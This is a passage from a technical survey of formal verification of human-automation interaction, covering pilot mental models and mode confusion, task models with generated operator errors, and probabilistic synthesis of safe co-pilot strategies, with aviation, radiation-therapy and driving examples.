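| Pilot presses "engage" | Fly | Fly |
| Sensors disagree | Watch | Fly |

After two events, the pilot and the co-pilot each leave the flying to the other. Describing the drop in the manual would warn the pilot that it can happen, but the pilot still couldn't tell when it had, so the interface has to change.

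An interface and user model are adequate only if the state the pilot believes the machine is in always belongs to the same class as its actual state. The user model must also include every mode change that the pilot can trigger or observe, and no changes that the machine will not make. Ukawa, Ushio and colleagues use a combined model of machine and user to look for similar faults. In what they call a *refusal state*, the machine does not respond to the user's command, which fits the dead capture button. A *blocking state* arises when an internal event changes the interface in a way the user does not know about.

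Degani and Heymann also reverse the process by deriving a user model from the machine model. Their algorithm merges states within a class wherever this creates no ambiguity. The reduced user model specifies what the display has to show and what the manual has to explain.

### Full control

Combéfis (2013), in *A Formal Framework for the Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions*, turns this idea into a property that doesn't require the analyst to sort the states first. It divides events into commands, which the operator gives, observations, which the operator perceives, and internal events, which the operator cannot perceive. Write C(s) for the commands that the system accepts in state s, and O(s) for the observations it can produce there. A mental model gives the operator *full control* if, after every sequence of commands and observations that both can follow, the system's state s and the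 mental model's state m satisfy

C(s) = C(m) and O(s) ⊆ O(m)

The pilot must know exactly which commands will work and must be ready for every observation the automation could produce. The second condition is looser because a pilot who is ready for a chime that never sounds won't be surprised.

In some systems, no pilot can have full control, whatever their mental model. In the example, after the pilot gives the command "engage", the co-pilot may be in Fly, where it accepts "release", or it may have silently dropped to Watch, where it accepts "engage". The pilot has perceived the same thing in both cases, so no mental model can match both. In general, an adequate mental model exists only if the same visible history never leads to two states that accept different commands. If a chime sounds when the co-pilot drops to Watch, the histories differ, and a two-state mental model gives the pilot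 full control.

However, the property has a serious gap. If one button replaced the two and switched between the modes, it would work in both modes, so C(s) would never change.

| Design | Smallest full-control model | What that model tells the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Two buttons, silent drop | none exists | – |
| Two buttons, chime | two states | which mode the co-pilot is in |
| One button, silent drop | one state | only that the button always works |
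| One button, chime | one state | only that the button always works |

With one button and a silent drop, the co-pilot passes the test even though the pilot cannot tell who is flying. To prevent this, the analyst has to make the test distinguish the modes, for example by adding an imaginary command that works only in Fly. The silent design then fails again, and the design with a chime needs two states. Combéfis likewise extends the model to preserve modes when looking for mode confusion. The analyst must then again decide which differences matter, as in Degani and Heymann's task specification.

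One of Combéfis's three algorithms generates the smallest adequate model by first removing the internal events and grouping together the states that accept the same commands. It then separates any two states in a group if the same event leads from them to different groups, and repeats this until nothing changes. Each remaining group becomes one state of the mental model. Another algorithm learns the model by testing whether the system allows particular sequences of events.

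Combéfis applied this to a model of a Boeing 777 autopilot. The whole model was too large, but a fragment covering airspeed and heading, with 7,680 states, reduced to a mental model with 25 states. The mental model can be smaller still if a display shows information the pilot would otherwise have to remember. In a smaller fragment, where the pilot turns a knob to select a speed between 248 and 252 knots, the mental model needed five states because the knob stops working at each end of the range. It needed only one state once the display showed the selected speed.

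Rushby proposes measuring the load on the operator by the size of the simplest adequate mental model. The 777 results suggest some caution about measuring that size by counting states. When nearly every variable of the larger fragment was visible, its mental model also shrank to one state, so the pilot would have nothing to remember. But the pilot would have to read a great deal from the display, because that state had 10,270 transitions, each depending on what was shown.

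When Combéfis took modes into account, he found a possible mode confusion in the 777 fragment. After the pilot presses the airspeed knob, the autopilot may be holding the current airspeed or maintaining a target airspeed, and it can switch from the first mode to the second without a command. Showing the pilot another variable would distinguish the two modes. *Automatic Detection of Potential Automation Surprises for ADEPT Models* (Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and Pecheur, 2016) later brought the full-control check to ADEPT, a tool for designing such interfaces, so that designers could run it while a display is still easy to change.

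### Where the pilot's picture comes from

Analysts cannot observe a pilot's mental model directly, so Rushby (2001), in *Modeling the Human in Human Factors*, proposes to "model the human" through plausible mental models instead. Training material is one source for these models. Rushby, Crow and Javaux (2000), in *Models and Mechanized Methods that Integrate Human Factors into Automation Design*, discuss questionnaires as another, with the analyst simplifying or refining the results to find the smallest safe model. Both sources have weaknesses, because training material describes what pilots should believe and questionnaire answers reflect the quirks of individual respondents.

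Rushby defends the method as a way to find designs that invite error, not to explain any particular pilot. If a picture that a sensible person could hold leads to a wrong prediction, designers have reason to change the autopilot or the training, even if they cannot name a pilot who holds it. This is a good defence of the disagreements the method finds, but it gives much less support to a result with no disagreements, which covers only the picture the analyst wrote down. Checking for full control does not require the analyst to choose a picture, but it establishes only that an adequate one exists, and pilots may hold a different one.

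Pilots may not hold one stable picture. The psychologist Donald Norman described people's mental models as incomplete, unstable and hard to "run" in the head. The analysis can account for some of this. Javaux and Polson suggest that people unconsciously drop the parts of a system they rarely use, and Rushby proposes simplifying the training model in the same way and checking the result. This approach does not cover a pilot who has the right picture but can't recall it in time or has no attention to spare.

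### Ten pilots and three hidden changes

Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014), in *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, consider Rushby's method seriously limited because it requires guessing the crew's imperfect knowledge. They assume instead that the pilot understands the autopilot's logic but may miss a change. Their model is a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places. One token marks the autopilot's state and another marks the state the pilot is aware of. A pilot's action moves both tokens, while a hidden change moves only the autopilot's. In the two-mode example, "release" needs both tokens in Fly. After a silent drop, the tokens are in different places, so "release" can no longer happen in the net, and the analysis reports a deadlock.

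They designed an autopilot, found three such changes in it, and tested ten general aviation pilots on all three in a flight simulator. The pilots had between 55 and 12,000 hours of flying experience and knew that the autopilot would behave unusually. Before the test, they had also recited its logic, practised all three situations and recovered from them.

The first change came when air traffic control ordered the pilots to level off below another aircraft. Because the speed was close to the maximum, the autopilot began to climb. One pilot avoided the situation by slowing down. Of the other nine, eight climbed too high and said afterwards that they had noticed neither the mode change nor the missed altitude. In the second situation, a brief overspeed disconnected the autopilot just before it was due to level off. All ten noticed, and seven dealt with it correctly, although half took at least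 18 seconds to make a first relevant move. In the third, the autopilot levelled off during a descent. Eight of the nine pilots who encountered this noticed, but only one resolved it. Only one reported understanding what had happened, and the others thought the autopilot had failed.

These results support the concern about hidden changes, but they also suggest that a single mental model is too simple an account. In the first case, the pilots had learned correctly how the autopilot works but lost track of its current state, which is closer to Rushby's "whoops" than to a false belief about the system. In the third, they saw that something was wrong but couldn't apply the logic they had explained shortly before. Mauro, in *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, similarly distinguishes inadequate mental models from inadequate information about the automation's state, and argues that they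 need different remedies. A clearer alert might have helped in the first case. In the third, the pilots needed an explanation, which Pizziol and colleagues suggest displaying.

The formal analysis had flagged all three changes without ranking them, but their effects differed greatly. The experiment tested only flagged changes, so it can't show that unflagged changes are harmless. Pizziol and colleagues accept that their method may miss conflicts, and that light-aircraft pilots have less experience of automation than airline crews. Simulation can add the timing and physical detail that these state machines omit. In *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013) use both methods to study an automation surprise involving an airliner's speed protection.

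### When the co-pilot changes

All these comparisons treat the machine and the user's picture of it as fixed. Combéfis notes that a user's mental model can evolve, and applies the analysis to the model as it stands at a given time. A co-pilot that learns from its pilot also changes, and an update can make the pilot's correct picture of it wrong.

A loose model can cover some of the changes that learning makes. Suppose the two-mode co-pilot sounds a chime whenever it drops to Watch, and learning changes only how much the sensor readings must differ before it drops. The model already lets the drop happen at any moment while the co-pilot is flying, so the comparison covers every threshold that learning could produce. If learning could add a mode or remove the chime, the analyst would have to repeat the comparison.

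A model without distances can't be used to detect when a pilot's expectation of a handover threshold is out of date. After months of flights, a pilot may expect the co-pilot to hand over when the sensors' readings differ by 50 metres, even though the threshold has since moved to 200 metres. An analyst could find this mismatch by including the threshold in both state machines and comparing the pilot's old picture with the new co-pilot. Rushby suggests the same kind of check for pilots who move from an Airbus A320 to an A340, so that their conversion training can concentrate on the disagreements. For a co-pilot that learns in service, the check would need to be repeated after every change large enough for a pilot to notice.

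## Writing out the pilot's tasks and generating mistakes

A pilot who understands the co-pilot correctly can still skip a step or press the wrong button. To analyse such slips, an engineer first needs a description of what the pilot is supposed to do. Human-factors engineers already write these descriptions when they design procedures, displays and training. They call this work *task analysis*, and it usually produces a task model.

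*A Systematic Approach to Model Checking Human–Automation Interaction Using Task Analytic Models* (Bolton, Siminiceanu and Bass, 2011) gives task models an exact meaning, so that a model checker can run the operator's task alongside a model of the machine. In later work, Bolton, Bass and others had the computer generate the operator's mistakes as well, so the analyst doesn't have to guess which mistake will matter.

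### A checklist with exact rules

Their language is the *Enhanced Operator Function Model* (EOFM). Its smallest unit is an *action*, such as pulling a lever or remembering a value. An *activity* groups actions or smaller activities that serve a goal, and it can have three conditions. The *precondition* must be true before the activity starts, the *repeat condition* determines when the operator does it again, and the *completion condition* is true once the activity has achieved its goal.

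EOFM has nine *ordering operators*, which specify how many parts of an activity are done and when. Six of them combine a rule about number (all the parts, at least one, or any number including none) with one about timing (one at a time, or overlapping). The other three require exactly one part, all the parts in a fixed order, or all the parts at the same moment.

In *Formally Verifying Human-Automation Interaction with Specification Properties Generated from Task Analytic Models*, Bolton, Jimenez and colleagues describe a pilot's before-landing checklist as a single activity with five parts in a fixed order. The aircraft is approaching the glideslope, the sloping path down to the runway, and a diamond on a display shows how close it is. The diamond first comes alive, then moves through "two dots" and "one dot" to the capture position, where the descent begins.

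| Activity | Can start when | Action | Complete when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override the ignition | The ignition light is off | Flip the switch | The ignition light is on |
| Lower the landing gear | The diamond is alive and the gear lights are off | Pull the gear lever | The gear lights are on |
| Set the flaps to 25° | The diamond has reached one dot and the flaps are not at 25° | Set the flaps | The gauge shows at least 25° |
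| Arm the spoilers | The gear-door light and the spoiler indicator are off | Arm the spoilers | The spoiler indicator is on |
| Set the flaps to 40° | The diamond has reached capture and the flaps are not at 40° | Set the flaps | The gauge shows 40° |

Spoilers are plates on the wings that slow the aircraft and reduce its lift. They can deploy too early if the pilot arms them before the landing gear doors have fully opened, so the pilot has to wait for the gear-door light to go out before arming them.

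At any moment, each activity and action is *ready*, *executing* or *done*. An activity changes state according to these rules:

- If its turn has come, its precondition holds and its goal is not yet achieved, it goes from ready to executing.
- If its turn has come and its goal is already achieved, it goes straight from ready to done.
- Once its parts have finished, it goes from executing to done if its completion condition holds. If that condition fails but the repeat condition holds, it starts again.
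- It returns from done to ready when the activity above it starts again or resets.

The ordering operator determines when an activity's turn comes. In the checklist, the landing gear activity's turn comes once the ignition activity is done, and it then stays ready until the diamond comes alive, when the pilot pulls the lever. If the ignition was already in override before the checklist began, the ignition activity goes straight to done and the pilot never touches the switch.

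### Connecting the task to the machine

A program translates the task into the input language of SAL (Symbolic Analysis Laboratory), a set of tools that includes several model checkers. Each activity and action becomes a variable with three values, and each rule becomes a permitted transition. The engineer writes the models of the operator's mission, the interface, the automation and the environment by hand. A co-pilot would belong in the automation model, with its alerts and buttons in the interface model. The models coordinate through a handshake. The operator acts only when the interface is ready for input, and the task continues once the interface has received the action.

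The translator can also derive properties from the task itself. For the checklist it produced 34, including this one for each activity and action:

G (executing → F ¬executing)

The property requires that whatever the pilot starts eventually stops. It failed for arming the spoilers, for setting the flaps to 40° and for the checklist as a whole. The gear doors in the model take between 10 and 18 seconds to open. In the counterexamples they took 16 seconds or more, and the aircraft began its descent before the pilot had finished, although the pilot followed the checklist perfectly every time. The model ends when the descent begins, so a task that "never finishes" is one that does not finish before then. The failures disappeared when Bolton and colleagues limited the delay to 14 seconds. An earlier analysis of the same model had missed the problem with the flaps.

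The 2011 study found a similar failure in a car. The driver sets the cruise control at a moderate speed and then accelerates to let merging traffic in behind. The traffic light ahead turns yellow, so the driver takes a foot off the accelerator, feels the car slow down and expects it to roll to a stop. Instead, the cruise control holds the car at the set speed, and the car enters the intersection on red. The violation disappeared when Bolton and colleagues added an indicator light for the cruise control and had the driver check it.

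The driver in this model doesn't remember switching on the cruise control. The researchers point out that giving the driver this memory would have hidden the problem. EOFM also assumes operators notice all the available information at every moment, so the successful recheck applies only to drivers who look at the new light.

### Generating mistakes one action at a time

All these results concern operators who do what the task prescribes. *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human–automation interaction using model checking* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, 2012) adds mistakes using a classification by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, which sorts them by what an observer would see, whatever their cause. A person might omit an action, repeat it, jump forward or backward in the task, or do something unrelated.

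The translator replaces every action in the task with a small structure that lets the operator perform the correct action, do nothing, repeat the correct action, or perform any other available action before, after or instead of the correct one. This last choice covers both intrusions (adding an action) and substitutions (replacing one). A counter records each mistake, and the operator makes no more once it reaches a cap set by the analyst.

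Even a short task has many possible mistakes. If one considers only the sequence of actions and ignores the conditions, a single mistake can turn the five-action checklist into any of 50 wrong sequences. Five omit an action, 20 replace one action with another, and 25 add an action. An analyst who adds mistakes by hand would probably try only the few that seem most likely.

This method can also represent wrong answers that the pilot's contract allows. Suppose the pilot's task is to agree with an alert when the GPS is wrong and disagree when the GPS is right. One omission produces a pilot who never answers, and one substitution produces a pilot who rejects a correct alert. Both pilots depart from the task, but the second still satisfies the contract.

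### The wrong key on a radiation machine

Bolton and colleagues tested the method on a radiation therapy machine modelled loosely on the Therac-25, which killed several patients in the 1980s. The machine treats shallow tissue with an electron beam and deeper tissue with X-rays. X-ray mode uses about 100 times as much beam current, and a metal spreader has to be in place to spread and weaken the beam. Without the spreader, an X-ray treatment can be lethal. The safety property rules this out:

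G ¬(beam = fired ∧ power = X-ray ∧ spreader = out)

The operator's task has three parts. The operator selects a mode by pressing X or E, checks the treatment data on the screen and presses Enter, and then presses B to fire once the machine reports that the beam is ready. Pressing the up key returns to the previous screen. The property holds if the operator makes no mistakes. With a cap of one mistake, the model checker found this counterexample:

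| Step | Spreader | Power |
|---|---|---|
| The operator needs to give an electron beam treatment | Out | Not set |
| The operator presses X instead of E | In | X-ray |
| The operator sees the wrong data and presses the up key | In | X-ray |
| The operator presses E | Out | X-ray, about to change |
| The operator confirms the correct data with Enter | Out | X-ray, about to change |
| The machine reports that the beam is ready | Out | X-ray, about to change |
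| The operator presses B and the beam fires | Out | X-ray |

The operator makes only one mistake, then notices it and corrects it exactly as the task prescribes. The danger arises because the machine moves the spreader at once but takes time to change the power. An operator who follows the task never switches between modes, so this delay doesn't occur when only correct behaviour is checked.

The researchers also checked the original machine without allowing the mistake of pressing X instead of E. The property held, so every violation with a single mistake involves that wrong key. The researchers then changed the machine, rather than retraining operators, so that it reports the beam as ready only after the power has reached the correct level. With this design, the property held with up to four mistakes.

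A co-pilot could have the same kind of flaw. Suppose a pilot selects the wrong landing site and immediately corrects it. If the co-pilot updates the name on the display at once but takes several seconds to calculate the new route, the aircraft will keep flying towards the wrong site while the display shows the right one. An analysis of correct behaviour alone could miss this, because a pilot who selects the right site at the start has no need to change it.

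### Lapses of attention

Some mistakes involve a whole activity. A pilot who loses track of a procedure may skip an activity that contains six actions, which the action-level method would count as six omissions. Bolton and Bass, in *Generating Erroneous Human Behavior from Strategic Knowledge in Task Models*, therefore added a second method based on what the psychologist James Reason called *slips*, in which people know how to do a task but fail to pay attention to something. In EOFM, an inattentive operator misjudges one of an activity's conditions, and the activity changes state when it shouldn't:

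- The pilot may skip an activity, which goes from ready to done although its goal is not achieved. In the checklist, the pilot might never set the flaps to 25°.
- An activity may end too early. The pilot might pull the gear lever and move on before the gear lights come on.
- The pilot may lose the place and repeat an activity for no reason.
- An activity may start at the wrong time. The pilot might arm the spoilers while the gear doors are still opening, which is exactly what the precondition is meant to prevent.

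Each lapse counts as one mistake, however many actions the activity contains. This method leaves out mistakes that come from following the wrong plan or having false beliefs about the system, because people can make them while paying full attention.

Each method found problems that the other missed. In *A Formal Method for Assessing the Impact of Task-based Erroneous Human Behavior*, Bolton, Molinaro and Houser combined the two by letting any activity or action break the rules for changing state. The operator can also delay a step, enter a wrong value or remember one incorrectly. They rechecked the redesigned radiation machine against this larger set of mistakes and found that it remained safe when the operator made at most one.

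The researchers then examined a procedure in which the crew of an Apache helicopter flies between targets, identifies them and asks for clearance by radio before firing. Friendly targets are on one side of a border and hostile targets on the other. No friendly fire occurred in the model when the crew followed the procedure. When the researchers allowed a single mistake, at one activity or action at a time, they found 39 mistakes that could lead to friendly fire. A model checker normally stops at the first violation it finds, so other mistakes at the same activities and actions could also lead to friendly fire.

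In one group of failures, a pilot remembers the wrong location, reads it out over the radio and receives clearance to fire. Bolton and colleagues report that this matches real incidents involving Apaches. The clearance is meant to be an independent check, but the person giving it knows only the location the pilot read out. A co-pilot could do better by comparing that location with the helicopter's actual position. An engineer could add this comparison to the automation model and repeat the analysis to see which of the 39 mistakes it would catch.

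### Teams that talk to each other

Bolton and Bass acknowledge in *Model Checking Human-automation Interaction with Enhanced Operator Function Model* that most of this work concerns one person and one machine. Later versions of EOFM add coordination and direct communication between people. In *Model Checking Human–Human Communication Protocols Using Task Models and Miscommunication Generation*, Bolton (2015) applies these versions to the protocols that pilots and air traffic controllers use for spoken clearances. The method generates miscommunications in much the same way as other mistakes, for example by replacing the value that someone says or hears.

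Suppose a controller tells a pilot to fly heading 090, and the pilot hears 070. The pilot reads back 070, and the controller corrects the error, so the protocol tolerates this one miscommunication. But if the controller also mishears the readback as 090, nobody notices and the pilot flies the wrong heading. A co-pilot that received the clearance separately could compare it with the pilot's readback. The co-pilot's alerts and the pilot's answers also form a protocol, and an engineer could test in the same way whether it tolerates a misread alert or an answer about the wrong sensor.

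EOFM describes what people do and say, with only a simple treatment of what they know. *Brahms*, a language for simulating how people and machines work together, gives each agent, whether a person or a robot, its own beliefs, which may differ from the facts. An agent gains beliefs by noticing facts, receiving messages or drawing conclusions, and its beliefs determine what it does next. Researchers have translated Brahms models of human–robot teams for model checkers so that they can check properties about beliefs as well as actions.

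In the sensor example, the GPS going bad is a fact. The co-pilot comes to believe it by comparing the sensors, and the pilot only by noticing the alert. An engineer could require that whenever the co-pilot believes the GPS is bad, the pilot believes it too before the landing begins. If this requirement fails, the counterexample shows whether the pilot missed the alert or noticed it but was too busy to answer. A louder alert might help in the first case but would only distract the pilot in the second. The co-pilot can also have false beliefs, such as that the pilot has understood an alert when the pilot has only silenced it.

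Including the pilot's beliefs makes the model richer, but the modeler has to write rules for how the pilot acquires them. A rule that the pilot notices every alert would bring back EOFM's assumption about displays.

### The limits of a clean result

When the model checker finds no violation, the result covers only up to the number of mistakes that the cap allows. In the study of attention lapses, for example, two repairs to an infusion pump worked with one lapse but failed with two lapses. How much assurance a cap gives also depends on the length of the task. Four mistakes are a lot for a radiation treatment that normally takes three key presses, but may not be many for a long flight.

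Removing the cap on mistakes doesn't work for every requirement, because the operator could then do almost anything, and Bolton and colleagues observe that a pilot can always cause a crash. But some requirements, such as the safety property of the two-sensor toy example, hold whatever the human does. The researchers suggest checking these with an operator who can take any action at any time. The redesigned radiation machine might pass this stronger test, since its protection doesn't depend on the operator, but the published checks allow at most four mistakes.

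The method also treats every mistake as equally possible. Pressing a neighbouring key counts the same as arming the spoilers when the checklist calls for the ignition switch. This helps find problems that nobody expected, but it can produce counterexamples that no designer would act on. The analyst can exclude a mistake that seems far-fetched and run the check again, but each exclusion brings back some of the guesswork that automatic generation was supposed to remove.

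Counting mistakes one by one also ignores the connections between them. A tired pilot who skips one check is more likely to skip the next, so two lapses may have a single cause. An analysis capped at one mistake would never consider a pilot who skips both. Some researchers add likelihoods to account for such differences. In *Analyzing the impact of human errors on interactive service robotic scenarios*, for example, the designer can adjust how likely each type of mistake is.

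A harder problem is that people don't always follow the task, even loosely. Bolton and Bass note that an operator in EOFM cannot abandon a task or resume it later. Suppose the pilot forgets to flip the ignition switch. The ignition light stays off, so the activity can't finish, and the fixed order prevents the modeled pilot from going on to the landing gear. A real pilot would probably notice the light and go back, or carry on with the rest of the checklist.

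Such dead ends can make a design look safer than it is, which is a mild form of vacuous proof. When the task model leaves no possible next step, the model checker abandons that run and never examines what a real person would do next. If the danger arises when the pilot improvises a recovery, the analysis will miss it. An analyst can reduce the risk by searching for dead ends separately and adding recovery activities, but each recovery then becomes another procedure that someone had to think of in advance.

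Researchers have also started from the surroundings instead of the task. In *Novel Developments in Formal Methods for Human Factors Engineering*, Bolton describes Abbate and Bass's work on *affordances*, the actions an object makes possible for a person. They modeled the objects in the environment, the objects' positions and the person's physical abilities, and used the model to find potentially dangerous ways of interacting with a cockpit door. Analysts can use such a model to find actions that appear in no checklist, but they can't learn from it why a pilot would choose them.

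## Predicting the pilot and deriving a co-pilot that stays safe

A method that generates every possible mistake gives likely and far-fetched mistakes the same weight. Designers usually know something about what people are likely to do. For example, pilots miss more alerts late in a long flight, and drivers close behind a slow lorry tend to change lanes. Some researchers build this knowledge into the human model so that it predicts what the person will do, then use the prediction to compute the co-pilot's behaviour.

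*Synthesis* derives the co-pilot's behavior from the safety requirement, whereas the methods so far check a co-pilot that an engineer has already designed. The engineer specifies which actions the co-pilot can take and what must never happen, and an algorithm works out a *strategy*, a rule for what the co-pilot does in each state. The strategy meets the requirement by construction, provided the pilot behaves as the model predicts.

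### Choosing alerts by calculation

If the prediction consists of probabilities, the model is usually a *Markov decision process* (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, an initial state, the actions available in each state, and the probability P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′. The co-pilot chooses the action, and chance, which includes anything the pilot does, determines the next state. Once a strategy fixes the co-pilot's choices, the model becomes a *Markov chain*, which is purely random. The probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so if the pilot's last rest affects the pilot's next response, the modeller has to include that rest in the state.

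*Probabilistic model checking* computes how likely a temporal-logic property is to hold in such a model. According to Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, researchers first developed it to check algorithms that make random choices, and in recent years they have increasingly used it to derive strategies. Requirements now include a bound. Eiras, Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Correct-by-Construction Advanced Driver Assistance Systems based on a Cognitive Architecture*, give an example for a car, in which the probability of ever coming too close to the nearest vehicle must be below 0.001:

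P<sub><0.001</sub> [F (distance < safe distance)]

An invented example shows how the calculation works. The GPS goes bad, and the co-pilot has time for five alerts before landing. Each time it can sound a chime, which the pilot misses with probability 0.1, or sound the chime and shake the seat, which the pilot misses with probability 0.05. The unsafe outcome is a landing with no alert answered. Write p(n) for the lowest probability of that outcome that any strategy can achieve with n alerts left. With no alerts left, p(0) = 1. Otherwise

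p(n) = min(0.1 × p(n−1), 0.05 × p(n−1))

In a general MDP, the equation for each state is p(s) = minₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) p(s′), where the sum runs over all next states s′. Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM solve these equations for all the states together.

The probability that a pilot misses all five chimes is 0.1⁵ = 0.00001. Suppose the requirement is 0.000005 or less, and the designer also wants to shake the seat as rarely as possible. Replacing one chime with a shake is enough, and it lowers the probability by the same amount wherever it comes in the sequence. The shake should come last, because then only a pilot who has missed four chimes feels it, which happens once in 10,000 approaches with a bad GPS, instead of on every such approach. The best strategy therefore escalates from chimes to a shake, even though escalation was not a requirement.

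### An operator who gets tired

*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (Feng, Wiltsche et al., 2015) applies this approach to an uncrewed aircraft that photographs six places along a road network. The aircraft mostly flies itself while an operator on the ground steers the camera. If a picture is poor, the operator has the aircraft circle again. At three of the places the operator also chooses the next road. Some routes cross restricted zones, where flying is dangerous or an adversary is more likely to detect the aircraft.

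Four features describe the operator:

- Workload is low or high, with probability 0.5 each.
- Proficiency is the probability of getting a good picture, for example 0.9 when workload is low and 0.8 when it is high.
- Fatigue sets in after a certain number of camera tasks and multiplies those probabilities by a factor such as 0.7.
- Route choice is a set of probabilities for the roads the operator may pick.

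With these values, a tired operator under high workload gets a good picture with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If the workload stayed high, that operator would need about 1.8 attempts per place on average, compared with 1.1 for a rested operator under low workload.

The aircraft alone has 63 states, and the combined model has around 60,000. Feng and colleagues used PRISM to find strategies that minimise time, fuel or the expected number of entries into restricted zones. In a mission covering three of the places, the fastest strategy took about 400 time units and entered restricted zones 0.75 times on average. Avoiding the zones altogether took at least 1,040 time units. The *Pareto optima*, strategies that cannot improve on one objective without doing worse on the other, lie between these extremes. The operator's habits in choosing roads affected this trade-off most, and fatigue affected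 it less than accuracy did.

Someone still has to choose a point on the trade-off. *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences* (2021) adapts the same case to people who can give only a rough range for how much they value saving time over avoiding risk.

The strategy also adapts to the operator's bad habits. Feng and colleagues derived plans that minimise fuel for two different operators. The best plan used 8 units of fuel for an operator who always avoids restricted zones, and 5 units for one who tends to fly through them. The second plan crossed a zone. The algorithm took the operator's risky choice as fixed and used it to save fuel, because the objective covered only fuel. An engineer who wants a safe plan has to include a limit on zone entries in the requirement as well.

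Feng and colleagues had no data on real operators, so they used fictional numbers that they say are consistent with published trends. In one study they cite, people watching for rare signals began to respond less often after as little as three minutes, and their response rate eventually levelled off at 70 to 80 per cent of its initial level. The results therefore show what the method can calculate but give little evidence of how much fatigue matters on a real mission. The model also leaves out some errors of judgement. *Behavioral Economics for Human-in-the-loop Control Systems Design* (2020) builds on the same set-up to study operators who are overconfident or who expect a run of successes to continue.

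Another approach starts from the operator's way of flying and changes it as little as possible. In a drone mission in *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019), the strategy inferred for the human violated the requirement with probability 0.496, and the algorithm found a repaired strategy that deviated from it by at most 0.038. Such small changes may also reduce the risk of automation surprises, since the aircraft does nearly what the operator would have done.

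### A driver built from psychological theory

Feng and colleagues chose their operator's probabilities by hand. A modeller can instead take them from a *cognitive architecture*, which *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) describes as a theory of human thinking in the form of a computer program. In one such architecture, ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational), a model has a memory for facts and a set of *production rules* such as "if the car ahead is slow, try to overtake". In each cycle of about 50 milliseconds, the model perceives something, selects a rule and acts on it. Feng and colleagues decided against such models because the models lack the concise mathematical form that synthesis requires.

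Eiras and colleagues turned an ACT-R model of a driver on a two-lane highway into a Markov chain for the driver and the car. The driver's decisions depend on *time headway*, the gap to the car ahead divided by the driver's own speed. A shorter headway makes the driver more likely to pull out, and a random error in judging distance makes the decision less predictable. To keep the model small, they calculated each lane change in advance and stored it as a single transition.

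Adding a co-pilot turned the chain into an MDP. The co-pilot can suggest changing lane, staying in lane or slowing down, and it can make small corrections to steering and acceleration. A number γ between 0 and 1 describes how readily the driver follows suggestions. If the driver would change lane anyway with probability p, a suggestion to do so raises the probability to γ + (1 − γ)p. For p = 0.2 and γ = 0.5, the probability rises to 0.6.

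In one scenario, the driver was travelling at 25 metres per second, 50 metres behind a car travelling at 15 metres per second. The probability of a crash on a 500-metre stretch was 0.489 for the driver alone and 0.242 with the best strategy for the co-pilot.

Real drivers come up behind slower cars every day, and far fewer than half of those encounters end in a crash. The model driver is evidently much worse than a real one in this situation, so the figures are more useful for comparing designs than for predicting accidents. Eiras and colleagues accept that the results and the assumptions about drivers must be confirmed with data. The second figure would still be important to a designer. If the requirement were a crash probability below 0.001, no strategy using these suggestions and corrections could meet it in this scenario, so the co-pilot would need stronger actions or would have to act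 earlier.

### Misses that share a cause

Multiplying 0.1 by itself five times assumes that each miss is independent of the others. Suppose that one pilot in a thousand is incapacitated throughout the approach and misses every alert. The probability that nobody answers is then

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.001

This is about a hundred times the earlier figure of 0.00001. Yet incapacitation only slightly raises the rate at which pilots miss a single alert, from 0.1 to 0.1009. An experiment that recorded only this rate would need several hundred thousand alerts to detect the difference reliably.

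Better alerts hardly help. Shaking the seat all five times still leaves a probability of about 0.001. Ordinary misses have become almost irrelevant too, since doubling their rate to 0.2 raises the total only to about 0.0013. To do much better, the co-pilot needs an action that works without the pilot, such as breaking off the approach. It also needs to know when to use it, and the missed alerts themselves provide evidence:

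| Alerts missed in a row | Probability that the pilot is incapacitated |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.99 |

After missing three chimes, the pilot has only a 45 per cent chance of answering a fourth. A co-pilot strategy based on independent misses would still use a 90 per cent chance and would probably keep chiming.

The co-pilot in this example can see missed alerts but not the pilot's condition, so the model is a *partially observable* MDP. The strategy has to depend on what the co-pilot can infer about the state, whereas in an ordinary MDP it can depend on the whole state, including the pilot's condition. Wang and Pinto list workload, trust, vigilance and boredom among the pilot's hidden states, and note that they are hard to define precisely or measure directly.

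One option is to estimate the hidden state with sensors. *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher, 2021) considers a car that keeps its lane by itself at up to 60 kilometres per hour and sometimes asks the driver to take over. Eye-tracking glasses and a smartwatch feed a neural network that predicts whether the driver would respond, how soon and how well, with accuracies of 96, 93 and 83 per cent. The system uses these predictions to classify the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive, and the co-pilot then chooses alerts and a speed.

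Even with two alerts and two speeds, there are more than 10¹⁴ possible rules for choosing which to use. Calinescu and colleagues searched them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies the best candidates. For each candidate, a model checker computed the expected nuisance, progress and risk over four hours of driving. They found it much harder to determine how quickly drivers lose and regain attention under each combination of alerts and speed, and those rates have to come from studies of drivers.

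An occasional wrong prediction about the driver is acceptable in a car because the car can stop itself if the driver doesn't respond. An aircraft co-pilot has no equally simple fallback, since it would have to find a runway and land.

When the probabilities are uncertain, the analyst can treat them as unknowns and check a range of values. *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2025) does this and proves rules for combining contracts that contain probabilities. With these rules, a pilot's contract could guarantee an answer to an alert with probability at least 0.9, which is easier to believe than a guarantee of an answer every time. If the proof needed an answer to at least one of five alerts, however, the contract would have to state the probability of that directly, because separate bounds for each alert don't rule out misses that share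 a cause.

### Playing against the human

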